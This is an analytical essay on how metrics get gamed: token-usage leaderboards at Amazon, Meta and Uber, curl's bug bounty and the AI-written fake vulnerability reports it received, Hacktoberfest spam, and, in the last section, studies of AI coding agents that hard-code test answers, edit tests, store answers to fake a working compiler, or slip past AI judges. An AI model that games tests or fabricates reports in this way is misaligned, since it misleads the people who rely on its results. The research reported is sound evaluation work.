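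Defenders also argue that heavy users may discover applications that others can copy. Shopify, an online retail software company, built the earliest token leaderboard that Orosz knows of, in 2025. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the biggest spenders what they were doing, which would also have embarrassed anyone who was wasting tokens. He learned more from the people with the highest cost per token, because they tended to be doing deeper work, than from those with the highest total spending. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and it cuts off anyone whose spending suddenly jumps until they confirm that the increase was intentional. This is the most favourable case on record, though it relies on the account of the executive in charge.

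One Meta engineer guessed that the company also wanted to train its own coding models on records of engineers working with AI. Records of people inventing pointless tasks would presumably be less useful for this.

Ankit Jain, founder of The Hangar, told LeadDev in *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026) that the mistake was managing performance with a measure designed for introducing a tool, not the metric itself. That is a reasonable defence of counting adoption, but not of ranking people by tokens. Amazon's weekly target counted only whether a developer had used AI at all, so someone who had already used it that week gained nothing by leaving an agent running overnight. A ranking has no such limit, and somebody is always at the bottom. Counting adoption also becomes less useful as a tool spreads, and by March only 16% of Uber's engineers were left to persuade.

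### Whether usage tracked output

The Amazon memo claims that token use and similar measures "correlate well with the outputs that matter", partly because the teams that embraced AI most were delivering more, but it gives no figures. Even if the correlation is strong, good teams may have adopted AI sooner, and teams with more work will use more tokens. As with other counts, the correlation doesn't show what would happen if the firm pushed everyone to use more AI.

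On the other side of the cost argument, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. If that is right, the engineer cost twice as much and produced at least five times as much. But he had found good uses for the tokens. A colleague who spent the same amount to avoid looking idle would also cost twice as much and might produce nothing extra.

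Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect token spending with improvements for customers, and Mint reports that he was finding the spending "harder to justify". Uber had an exact count of its tokens but still couldn't tell what the spending had achieved. This doesn't prove the tokens were wasted, since customer features depend on many other things.

Surveys mostly record opinions. In LeadDev's survey, 58% of respondents said their organisation measured the impact of AI by token use, while 57% thought this a poor way to gauge its value and 19% thought it effective. Rogelberg describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 frontline workers, in which 42% said regular AI use saved them about a day a week. Half said they weren't putting the saved time into other strategic projects. So even when AI saves workers time, a firm's output may not rise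 if nobody decides how to use that time.

The study of 802 developers described earlier offers better data, since it linked AI use to a rise in pull requests. However, the company set a target for pull requests, not tokens. The results support using AI, but they don't show that rewarding people for using it would have the same effect.

### What replaced the rankings

Some companies switched from encouraging AI use to limiting it. Since July, Microsoft has given each division a token budget, let staff see their own spending, and made a cheaper model the default. Jay Parikh, who runs the company's core AI division, said in an August email that tokenmaxxing was not the goal. Budgets and caps like Uber's limit how much gaming can cost, but they don't separate useful tokens from wasted ones. Staff who fear looking like light users can still spend up to the limit, and a strict limit could stop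 others from doing work worth the money.

Scott Wu, whose company Cognition makes the AI coding agent Devin, proposed ranking people by their output, which would bring back the problem of deciding what to count.

Amazon's guidelines go further in changing what the company asks of people. The company circulated the memo in September and published it on 27 October 2026, along with a revised job description for software engineers. The description focuses on engineers' impact on customers, the business and the team, because its writers expected any definition of good AI practice to look outdated within a year. The memo calls token counts, adoption rates and counts of code changes "deeply flawed", and warns that using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated.

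Impact is harder to fake than token use, since leaving an agent running overnight uses up tokens but doesn't satisfy a customer. The memo acknowledges, however, that results are slow to appear and hard to attribute, so somebody has to judge who deserves the credit. An engineer can then gain by choosing visible projects or claiming a larger share of a team's success.

Amazon also has replacement measures that are easier to count. Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive* reports that Marc Brooker, a vice-president at Amazon's cloud computing business, said the company looks at "feature velocity", which includes product launches and successful changes to live software. Teams can raise this by splitting a launch in two or making trivial changes, as they can with DORA's deployment frequency. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*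 (Tilo, 2026) describes another measure, "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. It is harder to game than a token total only if someone checks that the code is useful.

The memo's advice to managers is more promising. It tells them to look closely at teams around the 10th percentile of AI adoption, to find out why they aren't using it well, and at teams around the 90th, to see whether they are delivering more as a result. A team that wastes tokens to reach the top would therefore have to explain what it had achieved. But a team that inflates its usage from the 20th percentile to the 50th would avoid both checks, which is what the Salesforce developers were doing when they aimed just above average.

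Engineers who find that AI doesn't help with their work can also say so instead of gaming the measure. The memo calls this "a finding, not a failing", and asks them to write down the reasons and tell their manager. Managers must have used AI for real work themselves. According to Sina's *重磅｜亚马逊更新工程师标准，AI领导力也要升级* (2026), they should be able to describe one task where it helped and one where it didn't, and explain how they could tell. A manager could rehearse two such stories, but one who has done the work is better placed to recognise a pointless prototype. The new approach therefore depends heavily on the manager, and an engineer with a sceptical one may still find it safer to run the agent.

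Amazon has not given up the old numbers either. The memo concludes that it is appropriate for engineers to use them "with care and judgement" when thinking about their careers and their organisation's performance. As Tilo points out, it doesn't say whether the numbers count in formal reviews or promotions. Staff who doubted the earlier promise that token use wouldn't affect their reviews now have a published memo linking the same figures to their careers.

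## Paying outsiders for bug reports and contributions

A bonus per bug fixed gives programmers a reason to write bugs. One way to prevent this is to pay people who can't change the code. On a small project in the 1990s, Raymond Chen paid testers a few dozen rewards out of his own money. Each time he fixed a bug in his code, he paid the tester who had found it. He paid more for better finds, which gave testers a reason to look for serious faults.

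Nobody in this arrangement could profit from planting a bug. The testers didn't write the code, and every bug Chen wrote could cost him money. A secret deal between Chen and a tester would only have passed Chen's own money between them, whereas in the Defect Black Market a tester and a programmer could both collect from the company. That protection would disappear if an employer reimbursed him for the rewards.

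The main remaining temptation was for Chen to avoid paying by marking a real bug as invalid or not worth fixing. He liked to think he had decided on technical merit, but the testers could see how he closed each report and reopen it if they disagreed. He didn't say whether the rewards improved the program.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth has run a similar scheme for decades. He pays $2.56 to the first reader who reports an error in one of his books. For errors in his typesetting program TeX, he doubled the reward every year until it reached $327.68. By late 2001 he had written more than 2,000 cheques, worth a little over $8 on average, and many recipients framed theirs instead of cashing them. In 2008 he switched to certificates from an imaginary bank because he was worried about bank fraud. Readers kept sending corrections, which suggests they want the recognition more than the money.

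Readers can't put errors into Knuth's books, but a reward that doubles every year gives someone who finds an error in December a reason to wait until January to report it. Waiting is risky because only the first person to report an error gets paid. At $2.56, few people would bother to invent errors. Larger rewards attract more strangers, including some who report errors without checking that they exist.

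### curl's first five years

The best-documented example is the bug bounty run by curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that is built into most phones and cars. In April 2019 the project began paying outsiders for reports of security flaws through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. *curl bug-bounty stats*, by curl's founder Daniel Stenberg, covers the first five and a half years, when outsiders sent 477 reports. The project's security team confirmed 73 (15.4%) as vulnerabilities and 92 (19.4%) as ordinary bugs with no effect on security. Another 311 (65.3%) were neither, and one was still open.

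A low-severity flaw earned about $500, a medium one $2,500 and a high one almost $5,000. The program paid 27 people $84,260 for 69 flaws, or about $1,220 per flaw. One of those people, Harry Sintonen, found 25 of the flaws.

Stenberg called the bounty an undisputed success, even though two-thirds of the reports described no bug. Most of these took only a few minutes to dismiss. Some people had run an automated scanner and submitted its output. Others reported that curl's website exposed information, although the whole site was already public. These count as false claims here, but many of the senders may just have been careless.

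Reporters also continued to exaggerate the severity of flaws. Stenberg found that they usually rated a flaw several degrees worse than his team did. A medium flaw paid five times as much as a low one, so they had an obvious reason to do this, but the team made the final decision.

The curl team's incentives were the opposite of Chen's. For most of this period, the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund financed by software companies, paid the bounties and gave curl 20% of the money for each flaw. The project therefore earned more by accepting reports, yet it accepted fewer than one in six as vulnerabilities.

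Because a third party was paying, planting a flaw could in principle have been profitable again. Anyone can offer code to an open-source project, so a contributor could hide a flaw in a change and have a friend report it. The flaw would first have to get past the project's reviewers and tests, so this is much harder than planting a bug in one's own code at work. There is no known case of it at curl.

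### What a false claim costs

AI made false claims much easier to produce and harder to dismiss. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) shows an AI-written report that named a nonexistent function and included a debugging session and a crash that never happened. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that by July 2025, about 20% of the year's submissions were obvious AI inventions and only about 5% had turned out to be real vulnerabilities.

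He also estimated that each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for half an hour to three hours each. A report therefore took between 1.5 and 12 hours of staff time, or about 3.5 hours if each person typically spent an hour.

| Share of reports confirmed | Reports read per real flaw | Staff hours per real flaw (typical) | Staff hours per real flaw (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
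| 15% | 6.7 | 23 | 10–80 |
| 5% | 20 | 70 | 30–240 |

The table probably understates the change, because it assumes that reports always took the same time to assess. If dismissing a report that described no bug took only 15 minutes in the early years, finding each real flaw would have taken about nine hours of assessment. A rise to 70 hours would then be almost eightfold.

If the team's time was worth more than about $17 an hour, the 70 hours of checking per flaw cost more than the average reward of $1,220. The fund paid the rewards, but the team supplied the time, and some of its members had only about three hours a week for curl. A firm that budgets only for rewards leaves out the time spent checking reports, which may cost more.

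The sender's costs were tiny compared with the cost of checking. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents each. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding.

Paying only for confirmed flaws doesn't stop people from sending bad reports. The Internet Bug Bounty already had that rule, so most of the people who wasted the curl team's time earned nothing. But suppose one unchecked AI report in 200 happens to describe a real flaw worth $500. Each report then earns $2.50 on average, which is good pay if it takes a minute to produce rather than an afternoon.

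HackerOne lowered the reputation score of anyone whose report curl rejected, but a newcomer could open another account the next week. Stenberg also thought many senders believed what the AI had told them and were trying to help. A lower payment or a penalty would do little to deter them.

### What removing the money proved

Early in January 2026 the curl team received seven reports within sixteen hours, none of which described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026). The team stopped paying for reports on 31 January, by which time the bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg said that he wanted to remove the incentive to submit "made up lies". He also complained that reporters argued at length that their finds were important but seldom wrote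 a fix. This is neglect as the term is used here, because the bounty rewarded finding flaws.

By April, 15 to 16% of reports were again being confirmed as real flaws, and another 30% described ordinary bugs, according to *Nödrop*, by the Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen. Reports were arriving about once a day, compared with once every 50 hours in 2025. The 2025 rate would produce about nine real flaws a year if 5% of reports were confirmed, while the new rate would produce more than 50 if 15% were confirmed.

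When curl ended its bounty, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Reports fell sharply in February, but Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, didn't know whether the lost reward or the move was the cause. GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying. Reports then rose well above their level under the bounty. The February drop is therefore poor evidence that money had attracted the false claims or that ending payment reduces the number of reports.

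The false claims didn't return when the volume of reports did. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that they have been practically gone since spring 2026. Better AI is the most likely reason. AI tools had begun finding real flaws in curl while the bounty was still running. In August 2025 Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent, reported a flaw that curl confirmed. The next month the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible faults, mostly found with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath, which led to about 50 fixes.

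Curl's decision to stop paying can't explain why reports also improved at many other projects. At least 27 of them told Stenberg they had noticed the same trend. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he attributed the improvement mainly to better tools, and the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js described similar experiences.

Evidence also suggests that a bounty alone doesn't cause a flood of reports. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node.js and Rails. Over the four quarters before curl's decision, reports rose sharply at curl but stayed flat or fell slightly at the other projects. Stenberg still suspected that money was a large part of curl's problem, but he couldn't explain why the problem was worse at curl.

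Node.js then had a surge in security reports, receiving more than 30 between 15 December and 15 January, compared with its usual six or seven a month, according to NodeSource's *Understanding Node.js’ New Signal Requirement for Security Reports*. Node.js was still paying bounties at the time, so the comparison with curl may only show that the problem reached curl first.

Ending the bounty may still have reduced the number of invented reports, because people who sent them in the hope of $500 had no reason to come back in March. A good test would compare the share of false reports at similar projects that kept and dropped their bounties in spring 2026. Without that test, the safest conclusion is that curl could stop paying and still receive plenty of real reports. A bounty pays people for the effort of searching, and AI had greatly reduced that effort. At the old average reward, 50 flaws a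 year would have cost about $61,000, four times what the bounty had paid out in a typical year.

### Too many real reports

The higher confirmed share didn't make the team's work easier. If each report still took 3.5 hours, one a day would take nearly 25 hours a week, up from about 12 in 2025. Good reports can also take longer than bad ones, because someone has to work out what the flaw affects and how serious it is. Stenberg wrote that security work was taking up nearly all his days and that his wife had become worried about his hours. A manager who tracked only the confirmed share would have thought things were back to normal.

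Curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, in an account reprinted on the same page as *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). No emergency came up, and none of curl's paying customers seemed worried, though he couldn't yet rule out that attackers had benefited. In October, curl fixed 22 flaws in a single release. Anthropic had found and reported one of them, which was only the third high-severity flaw curl had published since 2021.

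Reports increased that month, with about ten new ones a day for several days, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026. From 26 October the team asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, so that more volunteers could help assess them. This lets attackers read about the flaws before a fix is released. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepted that risk because the flaws were minor and the team was overloaded. Curl couldn't simply ignore these flaws, because if it refuses to list a real vulnerability in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, the finder can appeal and someone else can list it.

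Exaggeration also continued without a bounty. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 findings that it classed as vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five. Of the rest, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. A reward therefore can't be the only reason people or AI systems overstate what they find.

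The 11% confirmed in that batch isn't directly comparable with the 15% of earlier years, because the team had deliberately begun to reject more of the far-fetched flaws, such as those that depend on an unlikely combination of settings. The confirmed share depends on the judge's standard as well as the quality of the reports, so anyone tracking it over time should rejudge a sample of old reports by the current standard.

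curl had a calmer week with eight new reports, none of them a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 21 November. By his newsletter of 5 December, Anthropic had sent another 25 findings, which the team had postponed until after its next release. The team was due to announce 19 vulnerabilities with that release. More people had contributed code to curl in 2026 than in any previous year, according to the same newsletter, and the project still paid nothing for reports.

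### The Internet Bug Bounty stops, and Node.js shuts out newcomers

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had financed curl's rewards, stopped taking new submissions on 27 March 2026. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. It paid only the first person to report a flaw, and only after the project had confirmed, fixed and published it. A project could also disqualify a reporter for abusive behaviour.

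These rules kept the fund from paying for invented flaws. HackerOne (2026), which ran the fund, said it stopped because AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, and did not cite false claims as a reason. The fund gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project. That split makes sense when flaws are hard to find. Once a project has more reports than it can handle, another report is worth little until somebody has time to fix the flaw, yet the fund still paid four times as much for finding as for fixing.

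The pause ended payments at Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, because the volunteers had no budget of their own. The project's announcement, *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, said it would still accept reports.

Node.js had already restricted who could send vulnerability reports. After the surge over the winter holidays, it required a score of at least 1.0 on Signal, HackerOne's measure of how well a person's earlier reports turned out. From 19 February it also stopped accepting reports through HackerOne from newcomers with no score. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) told these newcomers to contact the security team on Slack instead.

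A minimum score is harder to evade than the penalty that failed at curl, because someone with a bad score can escape a penalty by opening a new account, but the new account won't meet the minimum. The minimum also excludes honest newcomers. If every project set the same rule, nobody new could earn a score, so the rule works only while some projects remain open to beginners or offer another way in.

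Stenberg considered charging people to submit a report and refunding the fee if the report was good. With a $20 fee and a $500 reward for a real flaw, someone who is right once in 200 reports would lose about $17 per report on average, while a researcher who is right half the time would make $240. A small fee could therefore stop careless reports without discouraging skilled people.

He thought a fee would probably slow the flood but decided against it. Taking payments from many countries and handling disputes would add work for a team already short of time. A fee would also put off some people with real flaws to report, including those who find one by accident and have no interest in bounties. The case for a fee weakened once curl stopped paying, because it would then be charging people for free help. A company with a payments department and a large bounty might reasonably choose to charge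 a fee. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told The Stack that there are ways to deal with AI-written reports without ending a bounty, though open-source projects may find them harder to use.

GitHub kept its own bounty and changed the prices. In July 2026 it announced a separate programme for researchers with a good record, which pays $1,000 for a low-severity flaw, $7,500 for a medium one, $20,000 for a high one and at least $30,000 for a critical one (GitHub, 2026). One high-severity flaw earns as much as 20 low ones. To qualify, a researcher must have found one critical flaw, two high, four medium or seven low. The prices discourage padding more than the entry rule does, because a researcher who can split one weakness into several low-severity reports will reach seven sooner. GitHub's staff therefore need to decide which reports describe the same flaw.

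### T-shirts for pull requests, tokens for packages

Bug bounties pay for work that an expert checks, but some open calls have rewarded people just for the number of contributions they made. Hacktoberfest, run by the cloud-hosting company DigitalOcean, encourages people to contribute to open-source projects each October. In 2020 it offered a T-shirt, or a tree planted in their name, to the first 70,000 people who made four pull requests.

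A popular YouTube tutorial showed viewers how to make a pull request by adding a few words to a project's description. Projects were soon receiving large numbers of similar changes, such as adding "amazing project" to a page title. Domenic Denicola, who helped maintain the HTML standard, wrote in *DigitalOcean's Hacktoberfest is Hurting Open Source* (2020) that he and his colleagues had closed 11 spam pull requests on one project in a day. Each one notified hundreds of people who followed the project.

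Contributors could get credit for a pull request the project didn't need, such as one that only added an adjective, so they could game the count even though they couldn't plant bugs and collect rewards for fixing them. Under the original rules, a pull request counted unless a maintainer marked it as spam or invalid. Maintainers, who got nothing from the event, therefore had to do extra work to stop strangers from earning T-shirts with useless changes.

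DigitalOcean changed the rules within days. Projects now had to opt in, and a pull request counted only if a maintainer merged or otherwise approved it. This removed the reward for spamming projects that hadn't joined. People could still set up their own projects and approve each other's trivial changes, so the organisers also had to exclude projects that existed only to produce easy pull requests. In 2023 they replaced the T-shirts with digital badges.

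In October 2026, after a steep rise in pull requests written with AI, curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time. To send a third, a contributor must first finish or withdraw one of the others. The limit doesn't require anyone to decide who is a spammer, but it also slows down productive contributors.

The tea.xyz scheme shows what can happen when no maintainer has to approve the item. Its founder, Max Howell, wanted to reward open-source developers with cryptocurrency tokens. The more other software depended on a package (a bundle of reusable code), the more its developer would receive. He meant to direct money to small packages that many programs rely on and few people pay for.

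The trial version opened in early 2024, and people started gaming it before the tokens had any market value. Some sent well-known projects pull requests that would have falsely registered the sender as an owner. Others published packages with no useful code on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, and made them depend on one another. In April 2024 the software security company Sonatype counted about 15,000 such packages. In November 2025 Amazon's security researchers reported more than 150,000 linked to the scheme.

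Tea.xyz paid outsiders, as curl did, but it counted something they could create themselves. It treated the number of other packages that depended on a package as a sign that programmers found it useful. Anyone can publish on npm for free and without approval, so one person could write both a package and the thousands of others that appeared to need it.

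## Training and testing AI coding systems by tests passed

Companies that build AI coding systems also reward a count, usually the number of tests a program passes. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a computer scores each attempt, and training makes whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely. Each test runs part of the program and compares the result with an expected answer. Tests run automatically, so a company can score huge numbers of attempts without anyone reading the code. The score is much like a piece rate because it depends on how many tests the code passes, not on how it passes them.

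Reward hacking means getting a high score in training or testing without doing the intended task. In a well-known example, described in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), OpenAI trained an AI agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI wanted the agent to finish the race, but it instead circled a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, hitting them repeatedly while it crashed into other boats and caught fire. On average, it scored about 20% more than human players.

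Like planted bugs, the targets gave the agent an endless supply of things that counted but brought it no closer to the finish. The agent didn't create them, though, because the game put them back.

### The four kinds of gaming in code

In late 2025, OpenAI described a case that more closely matches manufacture. A training fault had rewarded GPT-5.1 for using its web tool, and the model learned to open the browser just to do arithmetic. The Amazon employees who ran agents on unnecessary tasks did much the same thing.

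A program that passes tests for something it can't do is the counterpart of a false claim. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The program Codex produced translated nothing; it recognised the test programs and printed answers Codex had worked out in advance with an existing compiler.

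An AI system can pad its count of tests passed by writing a program that handles only the easy cases. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) found programs that solved small inputs properly but gave the same answer for every large one, because that answer was usually right. They called such shortcuts heuristic solutions and counted them separately from outright reward hacking, since a programmer who is stuck might submit one as an honest best effort.

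An AI system can neglect what its tests don't cover, even when people supervise it. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line compiler under continuous human supervision, and its developers checked the compiler against more than 900 test programs. All of those programs were valid, so they didn't test whether the compiler would reject invalid code. Zhao and colleagues found that the compiler handled over 97% of their valid programs that combined several features, but often accepted code that breaks the rules of the language.

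### Tests that only a cheat can pass

It's often hard to tell whether an AI model passed coding tests by cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in ordinary coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to answer that 7 isn't prime. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model that passed must have cheated.

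GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% of a set of short, self-contained impossible ones. Large projects may offer more ways to cheat, but the models also had more tools for the first set, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Stricter instructions reduced cheating much more on short problems than on the real projects. On the short problems with directly contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose instruction to 1% when the researchers told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. On the real projects, stricter wording lowered the rate from 66% to 54%.

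Letting the model end the task by flagging it for a person worked better there. This option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and that of o3, an older OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Amazon made a similar change when it told its engineers that finding AI unhelpful was a legitimate result. In both cases, truthfully reporting failure had previously earned nothing.

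Letting the models see which tests had failed and try again raised the average pass rate across all models on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the average rate of cheating on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

Gabor and colleagues object that in many of these "cheats" the model corrected a wrong test, which a user might welcome. The models had clear instructions not to do that, so they still disobeyed, but this is less worrying than faking a result. The high rates also don't show how often models cheat when they could do the task honestly.

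*EvilGenie* gives agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, most of which can be solved fairly, and puts the tests in a folder where the agents can read and change them. On the 145 problems with fair tests, Codex running GPT-5 hard-coded answers to particular tests 0.7% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4 did so 2.1% of the time. Claude Code also submitted heuristic solutions to 20.7% of these problems.

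The other nine problems had tests that rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. Codex wrote in answers on four of them and Claude Code on three. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the increase fits the pay-per-hour calculation. An agent facing a faulty test has little to gain from honest work, much like the programmers in the Defect Black Market, who started planting bugs when the real ones ran out.

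These models are mostly from 2025, and later ones may behave differently. In *EvilGenie*, Anthropic's newer reasoning models cheated less than its older ones. Gabor and colleagues caution that the newer models also solved more problems, so they may have started cheating on harder tasks instead.

### How SpecBench measures the gap

Most users can't make their tasks impossible, but they can keep some tests hidden. Zhao and colleagues built 30 tasks with two sets of tests each. The agent can see and rerun the visible tests, which check one feature at a time. It never sees the held-out tests, which check whether the features work together. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test checks that it can do all three in one query. The held-out tests add no new requirements, because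 the written specification already requires these combinations.

If s_val is the share of visible tests a program passes and s_test the share of held-out tests, the gap is

Δ = s_val − s_test.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler with stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
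| Database with features that don't work together | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| Claude's supervised compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |
| Program that passes nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The first two rows come from a single run, in which Codex worked inside a search program that generated many versions of the code and kept the one with the best visible score. The run had already produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests. The search program then chose the version with stored answers because it scored 97%. A manager who promotes whoever has the highest count can make the same mistake, but might notice that the chosen version didn't compile programs.

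Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, so the visible score was a poor guide to which programs worked. The gaps were larger for bigger programs. The worst gap was 21 points when the reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points when it had more than 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is only a rough guide to the gap in any one project.

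More capable models had smaller gaps, but none reached zero. Letting the agents work longer didn't reliably shrink the gaps, and the largest ones often grew. This is clearer in an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include in the same paper, in which agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips. The visible test timed each piece alone, and the hidden one timed it inside a full training job. The difference between the rates of visible and real success widened from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100, seemingly because the easy, genuine improvements run out first.

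In that study, the researchers also asked agents to review their own work for cheating. The share of tasks with a visible improvement but no real one fell from 78.5% to about 60% at some settings and didn't fall at others. On a second set of tasks, one version of the self-review raised that share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

Adding more visible tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents some tests that combined features, the gap on the database task dropped from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task rose by 25 points. The added tests helped when the agent could do work that the earlier tests hadn't required, but not when the work was too hard for it.

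Δ measures how much the visible score overstates a program's quality, which is not quite the same as reward hacking. Outright exploits like the stored answers were rare. Far more often, the agent had built each feature separately and never connected them, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge isn't deliberate. An honest beginner who tested one feature at a time might leave the same gap. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so a small gap doesn't prove quality, and it makes sense to read Δ alongside the held-out score.

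The distinction matters less to software buyers than to people studying the models, because a database that passes every visible test but fails two-thirds of realistic queries is a bad purchase whatever the reason.

### Why held-out tests added little in EvilGenie

Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of catching reward hacking: held-out tests, an AI judge that read the finished program, and a check for changes to the test files. They found that the held-out tests added little to the other two.

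On the 145 problems with fair tests, six of Claude Code's programs passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Three of the six were heuristic solutions, one was a reward hack, and two were honest attempts wrongly flagged because they ran too slowly. The held-out tests missed three other heuristic solutions.

The main reason is that the researchers held out a random 30% of each problem's existing tests, up to ten. A shortcut that works on most of the visible tests will usually work on others from the same collection. Suppose a program always answers zero, and zero is right for 95% of the tests. It has about a 60% chance of passing all ten held-out tests. The original tests also covered some problems poorly, and holding out some of those tests couldn't reveal a weakness that none of them checked for.

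*SpecBench* hides a different kind of test, one that combines features. A database whose features don't work together can pass any number of single-feature tests, hidden or not, but will fail when a query combines those features. Contest problems are also short and have few parts to combine, whereas a compiler or an operating system has many.

The two studies also use their tests for different purposes. Gabor and colleagues wanted to decide whether each program was a cheat, but a failed test can also result from an honest mistake. *SpecBench* measures how far the visible score overstates the program's quality, so honest mistakes count too. Both studies support using held-out tests that differ in kind from the visible ones, but neither justifies accusing a person or an AI of cheating because of a single failed test.

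The AI judges did well in *EvilGenie*. On the fair problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But the test set contained only 12 true cases, and people checked only a sample of the programs that no method had flagged. Contest programs are also short enough to judge easily. Zhong and colleagues' AI monitors caught 86 to 89% of cheating cases on short problems but only 42 to 65% on real software projects. Judges are therefore weakest on large projects, where *SpecBench* found the widest gaps.

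A check for changed files flagged a handful of runs in which Google's Gemini agent had deleted or edited the testing script, but its programs were correct in all of them. The agent had probably learned in training to clean up test files when it finished.

### Training tasks that reward wrong fixes

These benchmarks measure finished models, but a model can also learn bad habits during training if the tests reward wrong answers. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for such tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real bugs with known fixes. An AI attacker tried to write fixes that passed the tests without solving the problem, and Rajan ran each one that passed alongside the correct fix to see whether they behaved differently.

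With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests for 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted a fix that behaved differently from the correct one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average was 57.8% on the same tests. Any such rate therefore depends on the attacker as much as on the tests, and a company whose tests are hard to game today can't assume they will be hard for its next model to game.

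Both figures probably overstate the danger in training. The attackers saw part of the correct fix, which a model in training would not see. Without that help, the rate for Sonnet 5.5 fell to 32.0%. Some of the fixes that differed from the correct one may also have been acceptable. Counting only differences on cases that the bug report describes, the rates are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

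The first version of the audit, published in June, gave 28.6% instead of 22.4% because, for three of the 14 tasks it called gameable, the supposed cheat was the correct fix. Auditors can make false claims too, especially if they tell an AI to find as many faults as possible and accept its count.

Rajan also examined records used to train a coding model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. The model's developers had kept only attempts that passed the tests, so passing served as the reward. Of 873 fixes that differed from the known solution, 19.4% gave a different answer from that solution on a case that the bug report described. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, and the range is 6.4 to 10.5% after allowing for a second AI reviewer's verdicts. Nobody checked these verdicts by hand. The equivalent figures were 5.4% for a second training set and 2.3% for one released in October 2026.

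Some of the wrong fixes handled only the exact example in the test, while others were ordinary incomplete repairs. Both count as successes under the reward. But Rajan doesn't claim that these fixes made the trained models worse, and cites an experiment in which training with leaky tests changed held-out results by only 0.20 points.

A coding test may have weaknesses that models rarely exploit. On DeepSWE, a newer set of coding tasks, the attacker found a way to game 9 of 112 tasks. Yet when Rajan examined 1,344 passing answers from five leading models, AI reviewers confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts, but it used different models and a different rule for what counts as wrong. Buyers should therefore check how an audit defines a wrong answer before using its figure.

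Repairing the tests is also difficult. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and the attacker could still game 23 of the 100 repaired tasks that Rajan sampled. AI-written repairs were often faulty. In one trial, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct fix. An AI judge classified seven of eight gameable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

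### Penalising the written reasoning

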